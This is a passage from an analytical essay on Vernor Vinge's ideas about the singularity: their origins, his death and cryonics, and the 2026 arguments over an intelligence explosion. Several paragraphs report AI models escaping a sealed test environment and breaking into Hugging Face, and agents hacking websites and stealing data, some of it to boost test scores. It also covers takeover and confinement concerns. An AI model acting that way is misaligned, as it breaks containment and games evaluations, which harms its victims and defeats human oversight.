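Vinge's death was especially painful for these readers because nobody can ride the curve without living long enough to reach it. The person who wrote the memorial comment was preparing a second post on possible cures for Parkinson's disease and regarded it as part of the tribute. Others asked whether Vinge had arranged for cryonics, which means preserving a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival.

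Supporters of cryonics think of it as a bet that offers a small chance of coming back, where burial and cremation offer none. It depends on the cold keeping intact whatever brain structures hold memory and personality, and on somebody later learning how to repair the damage. Nobody has ever revived a preserved person. But people who expect a superintelligence within decades can imagine it doing the repairs, so they see better odds and a shorter wait. Some people in the thread clearly reasoned like this. One wrote that Vinge had seen the singularity coming "earlier than almost anyone" but would not live to see it, even if humanity survived. Another would have given up a great deal to go back and improve his chances.

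LessWrong readers tried to find out whether Vinge had been cryopreserved. One checked the public records of two American cryonics providers, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, and did not find him in either. Another pointed out that Alcor had not updated its page since December 2022, when it added somebody who had died that August, so Vinge's absence from it did not show whether he was a patient. The Cryonics Institute's latest entry was for a patient who had died on 29 February 2024, three weeks before Vinge. A third reader remarked that an outdated web page did not inspire much confidence in an organization that promises to look after bodies for decades or centuries, but was reassured when somebody shared a more recent Alcor page.

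More's tribute was much better evidence than these lists, because he knew Vinge and had run Alcor for most of the 2010s. More wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, Vinge had not been preserved. He was partly upset with himself for not pressing his friend to make the arrangements, but wrote that Vinge "knew about it and made his choice". One LessWrong reader had already assumed that Vinge understood the case for cryonics and turned it down. Another, quoting More, allowed that Vinge might never have got round to arranging it.

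More did not give Vinge's reasons. Vinge may have thought that cryonics would not work. He may also have thought that too little of him would be left to preserve, since Parkinson's can damage memory and thought before death. His 1993 essay suggests a third possible reason, because in it he doubted that a mind that lived forever could remain the same person in any way that mattered. Many transhumanists assume that anyone who could live longer would want to, but Vinge, who gave them the idea of the singularity, may not have agreed.

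Templeton wrote that Vinge was born late enough to predict the singularity "but too soon to reach it", unless he had slipped into a bobble, one of the stasis fields in his fiction. Bobbles reliably preserve people into the future, while cryonics offers only a chance of doing so. However, the travellers in *Marooned in Realtime* emerge from their bobbles to find that they have missed the singularity.

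## Vinge in the 2026 argument over an intelligence explosion

By the summer of 2026, AI companies were using their own models to do part of the work of building the next ones. People disagreed about whether this recursive self-improvement would set off the intelligence explosion Good had described or slow down as the easy improvements ran out. On 25 July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, placed the world only in the "foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Days before Altman spoke, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

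Reporters disagreed about what Altman had claimed. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, defined the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses humans. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) replied that AI cannot yet make itself smarter, which answers Zahn's version better than Quiroz-Gutierrez's.

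Vinge had used "singularity" differently, to mean that people's models of the future would stop working. Altman seemed confident that his still worked, since he also expected the singularity to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Riemer and Peter, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, 2026). A year earlier he had written that the approach to superintelligence was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be", and Fortune (2025) placed him among those who expect a slow takeoff. Vinge thought people might never agree on when a slow takeoff had begun, so the quarrel over Altman's remark is consistent with one, but it is equally consistent with Altman exaggerating when no takeoff is happening.

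People could have this argument without citing Vinge's ideas. Altman's remark prompted Mental Floss to publish a list of seven novels about the singularity. The list included Vinge only as a novelist, for *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and Mental Floss credited Kurzweil with making the idea seem feasible.

### Noah Smith's doubts about the debate

Noah Smith had recommended Vinge's novels to his readers after Vinge died. In November 2026 he opened an essay on AI policy by calling Vinge "possibly my favorite science fiction author of all time", then used the fiction to explain an intelligence explosion. He wrote that most of the stories feature the singularity, which usually happens when AI passes some threshold, improves itself faster and faster, and becomes godlike almost instantly. Nearly every discussion of AI safety that Smith heard in San Francisco was about such an event, and he had come to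 doubt that it was the right thing to discuss.

He summarized the existing debate as a question of whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The technology writer Ramez Naam had argued in a guest post for Smith that AI could still automate only short stretches of research. Naam saw no sign of acceleration so far, and he expected each gain in capability to produce a smaller speed-up than the last, so faster progress would take exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas had similar doubts because they had found that each unit of progress took more resources than the one before.

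On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought AI research resembled mathematics in that a computer can check the results and a model can practise thousands of times. By his account, models had gone in about three years from failing at four-digit addition to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. He expected an automated researcher to work around the clock at ten times a person's speed, and so to do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person does.

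METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI accounted for most of a recent acceleration there, perhaps 80 per cent. Smith warned that METR had relied on the company's own index and on unpublished figures. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, was less cautious. He reported that Anthropic acknowledged its pace could be double that of 2024–2025, and concluded that, if so, the company had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. Whether an explosion will follow remains open, because that requires each speed-up to cause another.

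Smith's first reason for changing the subject was that if an explosion is possible, people can do very little about it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and "pace the frontier" had become the slogan. Smith pointed out that halving the rate of progress might move an explosion only from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He said people could use the extra years to be with their loved ones and try some new restaurants, but only a complete halt would prevent the explosion. He thought nobody could arrange a halt, and quoted Vinge's 1993 argument that competition would defeat any ban. Smith was a little more hopeful than Vinge, because he thought enough fear might bring about a slowdown, though never a halt.

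Smith uses Vinge as evidence here, but the evidence is fairly weak because Vinge mostly asserted the point. The passage also fits awkwardly with Smith's middle position, since a rival that would take advantage of a ban would presumably take advantage of a slowdown too. Vinge also left out inspection, the obvious way to make either a slowdown or a halt hold, so he doesn't help readers judge whether it would work. By the time Smith wrote, Amodei had asked AI companies to give outside safety organizations access to their internal models, and Altman had committed OpenAI to doing so, though two companies' promises don't bind the rest of the world.

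Smith also thought that alignment research could not make an explosion safe, because it would fall behind at once and the superintelligent AI would settle questions of alignment itself. But what the AI decides may well depend on what its makers built into it before the explosion. Vinge made a similar point in his 1993 essay. He thought people could not stop the explosion but could still choose its starting conditions. If he was right, two or five more years of preparation could be worth much more than Smith allows.

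Smith's second argument was that it might be hard to tell an explosion from the progress already under way. AI had gone from failing at arithmetic to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counted that as an intelligence explosion. At the current rate, he expected AI to be superhuman in most fields within fairly few years. He thought it would look like a god within his readers' lifetimes, whether or not it resembled the endlessly self-improving gods of Vinge's novels. Smith uses Vinge's more dramatic version as a contrast, since AI may transform the world without it.

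Four months earlier, in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (2026), Smith had written that artificial superintelligence was "certainly here" and that not much had changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion". People still drove to work and collected their pay, and slightly more of them drove long-distance lorries than ten years before. In July he treated the explosion as already under way, with disappointing results, but in November he treated it as a possibility that people were too preoccupied with. Both essays support his view that capability and upheaval need not go together, but they differ on whether superhuman AI had arrived.

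He also doubted that steadily improving AI would make the economy grow steadily. Businesses adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and it then raises productivity very quickly in one place until the gain is complete. Smith cited research on electrification and on computerized machinery, and wrote that each invention creates "little local Singularities". His use of the word was far from Vinge's, since a factory owner who installs electric motors can foresee the result quite well.

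### How sudden the singularity is in Vinge's fiction

Smith's account of the novels is only partly right. The Blight in *A Fire Upon the Deep* fits it best, but the Blight is an ancient mind that wakes up. Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that people have built, so even the Blight is an odd example of it.

In *Marooned in Realtime*, nobody can say how long the last step to the singularity took, because the characters missed it. The travellers who left last have the most advanced equipment, which suggests that progress had been speeding up for decades. The rogue program in *True Names* is powerful, but it answers people only after long delays because it can't imitate a human at full speed. *A Deepness in the Sky* has no singularity.

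The clearest exception is *Rainbows End*, which a LessWrong commenter read as the story of a slow takeoff. Rabbit may be a highly capable AI, yet the people around it still go to school and worry about their jobs. Smith's own description in July of superhuman machines alongside ordinary commuters is much closer to this novel than to *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

Smith's summary fits Vinge's nonfiction better, though even there Vinge took a slow takeoff seriously. Smith could have supported his second argument with Vinge's novel *Rainbows End*, in which AI changes the world without an obvious explosion.

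### Robert de Neufville and the forces on the way in

In October 2026 the forecaster Robert de Neufville asked in his newsletter whether people were approaching the singularity, and introduced the question with Vinge's 1993 essay. He used the thirty-year version of Vinge's forecast, which had expired in 2023. He also described it as a forecast of machines able to improve their own abilities, but Vinge had forecast superhuman intelligence and expected self-improvement only as a consequence.

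De Neufville then described the year's events. OpenAI had announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Anthropic reported that its models had written 80 per cent of its new code in May. AI agents had hacked an Australian government website and stolen data from private companies, and hundreds of them had worked together in the attack on Hugging Face to get better test scores. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent.

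The mathematics and the code are evidence of what AI can do, and the break-ins are evidence that its makers can't always control it. Neither establishes a singularity in Vinge's sense. De Neufville could still predict that a more capable swarm of agents might next compromise the banking system or the internet. He admitted he did not know whether a singularity was coming.

De Neufville's most original step was to take the metaphor from physics further than Vinge had. He doubted that Vinge had intended a strict analogy with black holes. Vinge did make the comparison in *Omni*, but his point there was that nobody can see in, whereas de Neufville was interested in what happens on the way. Close to a singularity, gravity pulls so much harder on the near side of a falling body than on the far side that it would tear a person apart before they arrived. In the same way, he feared the next few years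 more than humanity's final state. He thought the risk of extinction within a decade was below Hubinger's 10 per cent, but that society was not remotely ready for large numbers of intelligent agents.

De Neufville's essay takes its vocabulary from Vinge but hardly any of its evidence. Its recommendation, that nobody should rely on AI companies to regulate themselves, would be just as strong without any mention of Vinge, and might even be easier to defend. De Neufville did not answer Vinge's 1993 argument against regulating AI by law, an argument Smith built on a month later.

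### John Quiggin's old review

The Australian economist John Quiggin made the sceptical case by republishing his review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) wrote on 19 October that a current discussion of AI and economic growth had reminded him of an analysis he had already sketched. He used AI, "in its role as improved Google", to find the piece, and was surprised to learn that he had written it in 2005. He had first posted it on the group blog Crooked Timber as *Singularity draft review* (2005), and had already reposted it in *Singularity review repost* (2012), seeing little need to change it.

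Quiggin's review mentions Vinge in one sentence, as someone who popularized the term before Kurzweil did. The review argues against Kurzweil, and several of its objections concern Kurzweil's own claims. Quiggin thought that biotechnology had produced nothing recently as important as penicillin or the Pill, and that nanotechnology was mostly hype. Outside computing, he wrote, progress had slowed to a crawl. His copy of the book, for example, took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as delivery by steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time.

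Quiggin took only Moore's Law seriously. A doubling every two years means a thousandfold improvement in twenty years, and he asked what the economy would do with it. His answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is roughly the percentage by which people buy more of it when its price falls by 1 per cent. If the price falls a thousandfold, total spending on computing rises about fourfold at a constant elasticity of 1.2 and falls to about a quarter at 0.8.

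If the elasticity stays above one, computing takes over a growing share of the economy, and that share begins to improve at the speed of Moore's Law. Quiggin's example was communications, where he put technical progress at 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, then 70 per cent from about 1990. If the elasticity is below one, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Growth continues at the familiar rate of about 3 per cent a year only if the elasticity is very close to one, a condition economists call a knife-edge.

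Quiggin suggested one reason it might stay there. In some problems, such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes many times more computation than the last. (He called such problems polynomial, but a commenter pointed out that he had described exponential ones.) In 2026 Naam made much the same point about AI research, so Quiggin had some grounds for saying that his review anticipated the current debate.

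The new subtitle, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", is a joke about forecasts that never get any closer, and the old review doesn't support 20 years as a literal estimate. In 2005 Quiggin was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he would not rule out an extraordinary burst of growth and thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for. When he posted the review yet again on 29 November, he wrote in his introduction to *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) that superintelligent agents, if they became real, would make AI grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise AI might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and most of the money spent on giant data centres would be lost. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but thought no one could tell for sure.

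Quiggin's argument bears less directly on Vinge than on Kurzweil, because Vinge's forecast was about minds, not computing's share of the economy. On one point the review even helps Vinge, who had expected improvements in hardware to level off in the early 2000s if the singularity was impossible. Quiggin was not trying to help the case for a singularity, but in 2005 he saw no sign that those improvements were slowing.

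He still advised readers to treat the singularity as science fiction, and recommended two novels by Ian McDonald and Charles Stross to get a feel for the ideas.

### Vinge in 2024 and in 2026

The people who wrote about Vinge in 2024 mostly wanted to explain why he mattered, and they used recent progress in AI to do it. In 2026 Smith and de Neufville wanted to explain AI, so they had no reason to be gentle with him or to cover his life. They borrowed only a plot, a quotation or a metaphor from him.

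Writers in the 2026 argument also drew on different parts of Vinge's work than the obituaries had. The obituaries quoted his thirty-year prediction but left out his claim that nobody could prevent it from coming true. That claim added little to an account of his career, but it became his most useful passage in the argument about slowing AI down.

Vinge's 1993 forecast runs until the end of 2030, and these writers disagree about whether events are fulfilling it. Altman said the singularity had come. Smith thought in July that superintelligence was already here, and in November that AI would soon be superhuman in most fields. De Neufville didn't know, and Quiggin expected a long wait. They disagree partly because they were not all asking about the same thing. One reader of de Neufville's essay asked "capable of what?" when told that people would soon no longer be the most capable or intelligent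 actors.

Smith wrote about Vinge both times, so the change is clearest in his work. In 2024 he praised the emotional depth of the characters and recommended which novel to read next. When he cited the novels in 2026, it was for their gods, and he hoped to persuade his readers to argue about something else.

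## What can be credited to Vinge: the word, the idea and the concern about risk

People who praised Vinge after his death often credited him with coining the word "singularity", coming up with the idea behind it and alerting people to the danger, without distinguishing between these claims. Locus, for example, said he was noted for introducing "the technological singularity concept", which could mean the word or the idea. Each claim could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

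### The word

Vinge said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. He probably did, but the evidence is his own memory nineteen years later. The phrase certainly appeared in his *Omni* article of January 1983. SF Dictionary, which traces science-fiction terms to their earliest printed use, starts its entry with that article and still asks readers to look for anything older. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (2012), by a blogger who calls himself Socrates, includes a scan of the magazine page. Vinge's famous essay followed in 1993.

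Many people still date the word to the 1993 essay. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term technological singularity* wrote that the essay "coined the word". The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, knew that Vinge had been speaking about the subject in the 1980s but called the essay his first article on it. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* misdates the *Omni* article to January 1993. It also gives the essay's first heading, "What is the Singularity?", as its title.

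The term cannot date from 1993, because the essay's list of sources includes the earlier *Omni* article. The dictionary also quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, published in the magazine *Analog*, that uses the word more loosely. In it, one character asks another whether they have heard of Singularity and names Vinge as the person who envisioned it. The character explains it as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up, and doesn't mention superhuman intelligence.

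The essay probably displaced the article because it was much easier to find. Vinge let anyone copy the essay for noncommercial use if they copied all of it, and people put it on websites, while the article was 900 words in an old magazine.

An earlier use of the word makes it harder to defend the claim that Vinge coined it. Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation with his friend John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the modern computer and who died in February 1957. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that it seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people's lives could not go on as they had before.

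Ulam doesn't clearly attribute the word "singularity" to von Neumann, though most people who cite this sentence do. Just before it, he quotes von Neumann directly on the possibility that humanity might lose its present curiosity about science. He then reports the conversation about technology without quotation marks and without saying who said what. Ulam was also a mathematician, and "singularity" could have been his own summary. Vinge was more definite in 1993, when he wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity".

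The adjective "essential" may also be meaningful. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, Templeton credited Vinge with the term but thought it a poor choice because scientists already used it in a narrower sense. For example, the function 1/*x* has a singularity at zero, where it is undefined, and its magnitude grows without limit as *x* approaches zero. An essential singularity is more erratic. If *x* can be a complex number, the function e^(1/*x*) takes every value except zero infinitely many times in any region around zero, however small, so it doesn't approach any particular value, or infinity, as *x* nears zero.

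This fits Vinge's idea of a failure of foresight better than it fits a curve that shoots upwards. But Ulam also wrote that von Neumann liked to make ironic remarks about history in mathematical language, so it may be a mistake to read a technical definition into a joke between friends.

It's unclear whether Vinge got the word from them. Michael Swanwick, in his tribute on Flogging Babel, wrote as though Vinge had taken it from von Neumann, but Vinge's account in 2001 suggests otherwise. He said he looked for precursors when NASA asked him to give a talk in 1992 or 1993, and he mentioned Ulam's memoir only in that connection. If he first read it then, he had chosen the same word independently a decade earlier. He may instead have come across it earlier and forgotten. Either way, Vinge deserves credit for the phrase "technological singularity" and for getting people to use it, but he wasn't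 the first to apply "singularity" to a break in human history.

### The idea

I. J. Good, who had broken German codes under Alan Turing during the war, had worked out the central mechanism by 1965. The science writer Adam Becker gives the history in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). In a 1951 book review, Good guessed that a machine would overtake the human intellect at about the time it could do its own programming. In 1962, he wrote that a computer able to design a better computer would produce "an explosive development in science".

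In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good put the argument in its lasting form. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

The idea of machines designing better machines appeared in fiction before Vinge used it. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), computers design more advanced computers. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), mathematicians spend years designing an electronic brain that is good at calculation, then use it to design a more complicated one, and repeat the process ten times. The resulting Machines run the world economy, and no human can check how they work. Becker describes the passage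 as the singularity before it had that name.

Vinge openly acknowledged his sources in the 1993 essay, quoting both Ulam and Good at length and listing 32 annotated references, with "an occasional plea for bibliographical help". One plea concerned the "Meta-Golden Rule", a saying he remembered hearing in the 1960s and attributed to Good, under which people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge loved the rule but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains. The list also includes Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, which Vinge cited for its nightmarish version of humanity waking up as a single networked mind.

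Vinge also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. He read Ulam's sentence as describing ordinary technical progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected a glut of inventions that people would never properly absorb. Good's account included superhuman intelligence, so Vinge's must differ from it in some other way.

Vinge's contribution to the idea was mainly the limit on prediction. Good argued that machines would leave people behind, and Ulam reported that human affairs could not continue as before, but neither said that people would be unable to foresee what came next. People can foresee some drastic changes, as a farmer in 1800 might have foreseen that railways would end his way of life. Vinge argued that this change would be different because the inventors would no longer be human, and people cannot work out in advance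 what a much cleverer mind will think of. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in a collection of early predictions about the internet, he said he had chosen the word "singularity" because things were "completely unknowable" beyond that point.

He had learned this as a young writer. When he tried to write about a human of amplified intelligence, John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, sent the story back and told him that he couldn't write it, and neither could anyone else. Campbell had in 1932 imagined computers designing computers, so he had seen both halves of the idea, but Vinge turned the difficulty of writing such a story into a claim about the real future.

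Good had offered dates before Vinge did, although people often count the date of the forecast as another of Vinge's additions. In 1962 Good thought his self-designing computer would probably exist by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Vinge's forecast was better made because it had an early limit as well as a late one, so it could be wrong in either direction. He also tied it to the measured growth of computer hardware, a trend he took from Hans Moravec.

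One LessWrong commenter remembered Vinge later moving the deadline to 2035. But in notes for a talk to an AI conference in July 2010, Vinge (2010) repeated the original range of 2005 to 2030 and said he still thought the singularity was likely on that schedule. He may have suggested other dates in conversation, but his later notes support holding him to 2030.

His other addition was to treat several lines of research as routes to the same event, so his singularity, unlike Good's intelligence explosion, didn't need a machine. Others had already written about the separate routes. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote about amplifying intelligence in 1956, and the engineer Douglas Engelbart published a plan for augmenting the human intellect with computers in 1962.

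By 2010 his list no longer had a separate entry for biology, and he had added "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors that might become intelligent together. He counted hundreds of thousands of researchers working on the various routes, many of them unaware that they were contributing, and considered this breadth one of the strongest arguments that the singularity would happen.

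That argument is stronger the more independent the routes are. If each of four routes has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 76 per cent when they are independent, but only 30 per cent when they all succeed or fail together. Vinge had written in 1993 that most of his routes depended on better hardware, and Digital Gaia plainly does too, so the figure in this example would be somewhere between the two.

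### Earlier warnings

In the 1993 essay, Vinge raised the possibility of human extinction and doubted that confinement or built-in rules would keep a superhuman machine safe. This is the best evidence for calling him a founder of concern about AI risk. He came to that concern some time after he began using the word "singularity". The *Omni* article is about foresight, and in a 1986 afterword to *Marooned in Realtime* he thought it very unlikely that the singularity would simply make the human race vanish.

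Others had worried about machines long before that. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip humans, and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". He told BBC listeners the same year that even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, humans as a species would feel greatly humbled. He didn't dwell on how machines might take control or propose any research to prevent it.

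Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was more exact. He wrote in *Science* in 1960 that if a machine acts too quickly for people to interfere once they have started it, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This is very close to what researchers now call the alignment problem. Vinge's worry about rules was that safe machines would lose out to dangerous ones, but Wiener's machine could do harm even without competitors, by carrying out a badly chosen instruction.

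Good saw the difficulty in 1965, when he specified that the machine must be docile. But he opened the same paper by stating that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998, five years after Vinge's essay, that "survival" should probably be "extinction". Vinge's essay is therefore an earlier and much clearer warning than anything in Good's published argument, although the mechanism it describes came from Good.

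The nearest predecessor was Eric Drexler, who discussed superhuman machines as a threat in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and proposed confining them. Vinge responds to that proposal in his essay. His 32 sources include neither Turing nor Wiener, so a reader who learned the history from him would have thought the concern was more recent than it was.

Vinge's contribution was to write one short essay, which anybody could copy, that brought together the possibility of extinction, reasons to doubt the obvious safeguards, an argument that competition would defeat a ban, and a date within most readers' lifetimes. Some of these had appeared earlier, but they were scattered across a lecture, a science journal and a book on nanotechnology.

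### What Yudkowsky took from him

Vinge's most important follower was Eliezer Yudkowsky. In September 1998 Yudkowsky described how he first encountered the idea in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group that Max More had helped to start. He had imagined a fairly ordinary science-fiction future for himself, with a galaxy to explore and effective immortality, until he borrowed *True Names* from the library. On page 47, he read that human history would reach a kind of singularity, where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

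Eliezer Yudkowsky's first thought was that Vinge was right, and his second was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." His essay "Staring into the Singularity" came out within months.

Yudkowsky states his debt to Vinge very plainly. He came to the subject through a library book of Vinge's stories, but the passage that changed his life was nonfiction. It must come from Vinge's commentary in the 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, because Vinge wrote the novella *True Names* before he had the term "singularity".

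Vinge led Yudkowsky to his career, but the statement is weaker evidence that Vinge also taught him to worry about AI. "Staring into the Singularity" is an enthusiast's essay, written when Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superhuman AI. He later wrote that he only gradually came to see how dangerous such a machine would be. Vinge's warning had been in print all that time, but Yudkowsky apparently came to fear AI on his own.

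He certainly had every chance to come across the warning. In the same month as his message, Hanson ran a debate about Vinge's idea. Hanson invited 34 people to write comments, including Good, Drexler, Moravec, Marvin Minsky, David Brin, More, Yudkowsky and a young philosopher called Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) later brought AI risk to a wide audience. Thirteen of the 34 did, Vinge replied to them, and then everybody argued on the Extropians' list for two weeks. Hanson left readers to judge whether the debate had succeeded, but it shows that several of the people who later shaped the field were arguing with or about Vinge in 1998.

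Yudkowsky's institute ran a yearly Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012, then changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By that time he had become unhappy with the word. In 2007 he separated three ideas that people called the singularity. Kurzweil's was accelerating change, Vinge's was an event horizon past which nobody can see, and Good's was the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought the three conflicted, since Kurzweil confidently drew curves through the period that Vinge said nobody could predict. His own case for danger relied on Good's idea.

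### Trusting a successor

Technical papers still use Vinge's name for a problem that follows from his limit on prediction. If you write a chess program that plays better than you do, you can't predict its moves, because if you could, you would make them yourself and play just as well. But you can predict that it will beat you, because you know it is designed to win and plays better than you do.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, researchers at MIRI, asked in 2015 how a machine could reason in this way about its own replacement. They called such reasoning "Vingean reflection", and used "Vingean principle" to mean that nobody can predict in detail what a cleverer agent will do.

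A program might run the robots in a warehouse and have to make sure they never hit a person. If it designs a more intelligent replacement, it has to decide whether to hand over the controls. It can't check all the replacement's future decisions, because a program that could work those out wouldn't need replacing. It has to establish something more general, for instance that the replacement never moves a robot until it has proved the move safe.

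The old program must also prove that whatever the replacement proves is true. If both programs use the same rules of proof, the old one has to show that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out for any consistent system strong enough to do arithmetic. Such a system can prove "if this system can prove the statement, then the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove. The old program can verify a replacement with weaker rules, but then each generation can prove less than the one before, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

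Letting programs trust their successors creates another problem. Suppose a program must eventually press a button, but leaves the job to its successor whenever it can prove that the successor will make sure it gets pressed. Every generation finds the same proof, so none ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed several partial solutions to these problems. They thought real machines were unlikely to rely entirely on formal proof, but could find no better model of how one mind might reason in general terms about a smarter one. The work has had little visible effect on language models, whose safety companies assess by testing rather than proof.

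Research on Vingean reflection accepts Vinge's claim that people can't predict what a superhuman mind will do, but rejects his stronger claim, made to *Wired*, that everything about it would be "completely unknowable". If that were true, nobody could have grounds for trusting one design over another. The research is worth doing only if people can know some things about such a mind, such as its aims. Asimov's story had described a world without that knowledge. After ten generations, the coordinator of the world government asks the engineers to check the Machines and learns that they can't.

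The name is a tribute and doesn't mean that Vinge worked on the problem. His own list of his nonfiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, consists mostly of talks. It includes a 2012 talk called "The Disaster Stack" but no technical paper about making AI safe. He taught, wrote fiction and gave talks, and the accounts of his life don't credit him with founding an institute.

In the 2010 talk, Vinge did offer some reasons for hope. Humans have a head start and might influence the early stages. Machines might always need living things, just as complex organisms need simpler ones. Even if they didn't, Vinge thought they should welcome having people around, because any kind of being can suffer a disaster and humans would make a good "all-purpose backup". The last argument is ingenious, but a backup population doesn't have to be large or happy. Machines could keep a few thousand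 people somewhere safe and still end the human era.

### The idea's ancestry as a reason for distrust

Some critics have used this same history to argue against the idea. Becker is fairly mild about Vinge himself. He writes that Vinge took von Neumann's concept and its name "and ran with it", which assumes that Vinge borrowed them, though Vinge's own account doesn't support that. But he also notes that Vinge mostly refused to guess what life after the singularity would be like. When people pressed him, Vinge would ask why they thought he had called it the singularity.

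Becker traces the trouble to the people who took up the idea. The Extropians were already looking for a way to transcend human limits, and most of them didn't share Vinge's reluctance. Bostrom was active on their mailing list as a graduate student, and Kurzweil quoted More's principles in *The Singularity Is Near*. Becker thinks the idea appeals to such people because it would turn every problem in politics and economics into a single computing problem. Asimov's Machines, which quietly manage humanity for its own good, already had that appeal.

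The description suits Kurzweil much better than Vinge, who expected the new era to be too strange to call good or evil. Transhumanists did make Vinge one of their classics, though. More and Natasha Vita-More reprinted the essay as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*. In the conference version, Vinge wrote "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge of change". The anthology has only "We are on the edge of change", as does *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a variant from the year of the conference. The cut was probably meant only to make the sentence read better, but it also made the sentence present the claim as a fact rather than as something Vinge was arguing for.

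The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher case in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, a few weeks after Vinge died. They grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, belief in the singularity, effective altruism and three related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced them all to early twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the companies racing to build general AI have inherited eugenicists' habits of ranking people by intelligence and promising a utopia to those who meet the standard.

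Of the four routes Vinge listed in 1993, biological improvement of the human intellect is closest to what they object to. In the same essay he relayed a reviewer's warning that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create a sinister elite, and by 2010 he no longer treated biological improvement as a separate route. His idea of dangerous machines comes from Good's observation that machines could design machines, not from eugenics.

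Other critics compare the singularity to religious belief. SF Encyclopedia notes that a character in a 1998 novel by Ken MacLeod calls it "the Rapture for nerds", after the belief that God will lift the faithful up to heaven. Scholars of religion have taken the comparison seriously. Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* presents papers from a conference at a British centre for the study of apocalyptic movements.

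Vinge had anticipated the comparison with religion. In the 1986 afterword, which Becker quotes, he called it an "ironic accident of the calendar" that a real singularity was approaching just as the year 2000 was stirring up religious hopes. In 2010 he answered that if a world of intelligent dust resembled any religion, it would be animism, the belief that spirits live in ordinary objects. He thought people could find religious parallels everywhere because technology had begun to touch on the deepest questions about mind. Yudkowsky was blunter when Horgan asked, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, whether he was religious. He said no, and that humanity should treat religion as a mistake to admit and move on from.

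None of these accounts of the idea's origins can show that it is false. Johannes Kepler looked for patterns in the planets' movements partly because he believed that God had built the heavens on geometry, but he was still right that the orbits are ellipses. To refute Good's argument, a critic has to show that a machine could not design better machines, or that the improvements would soon stop.

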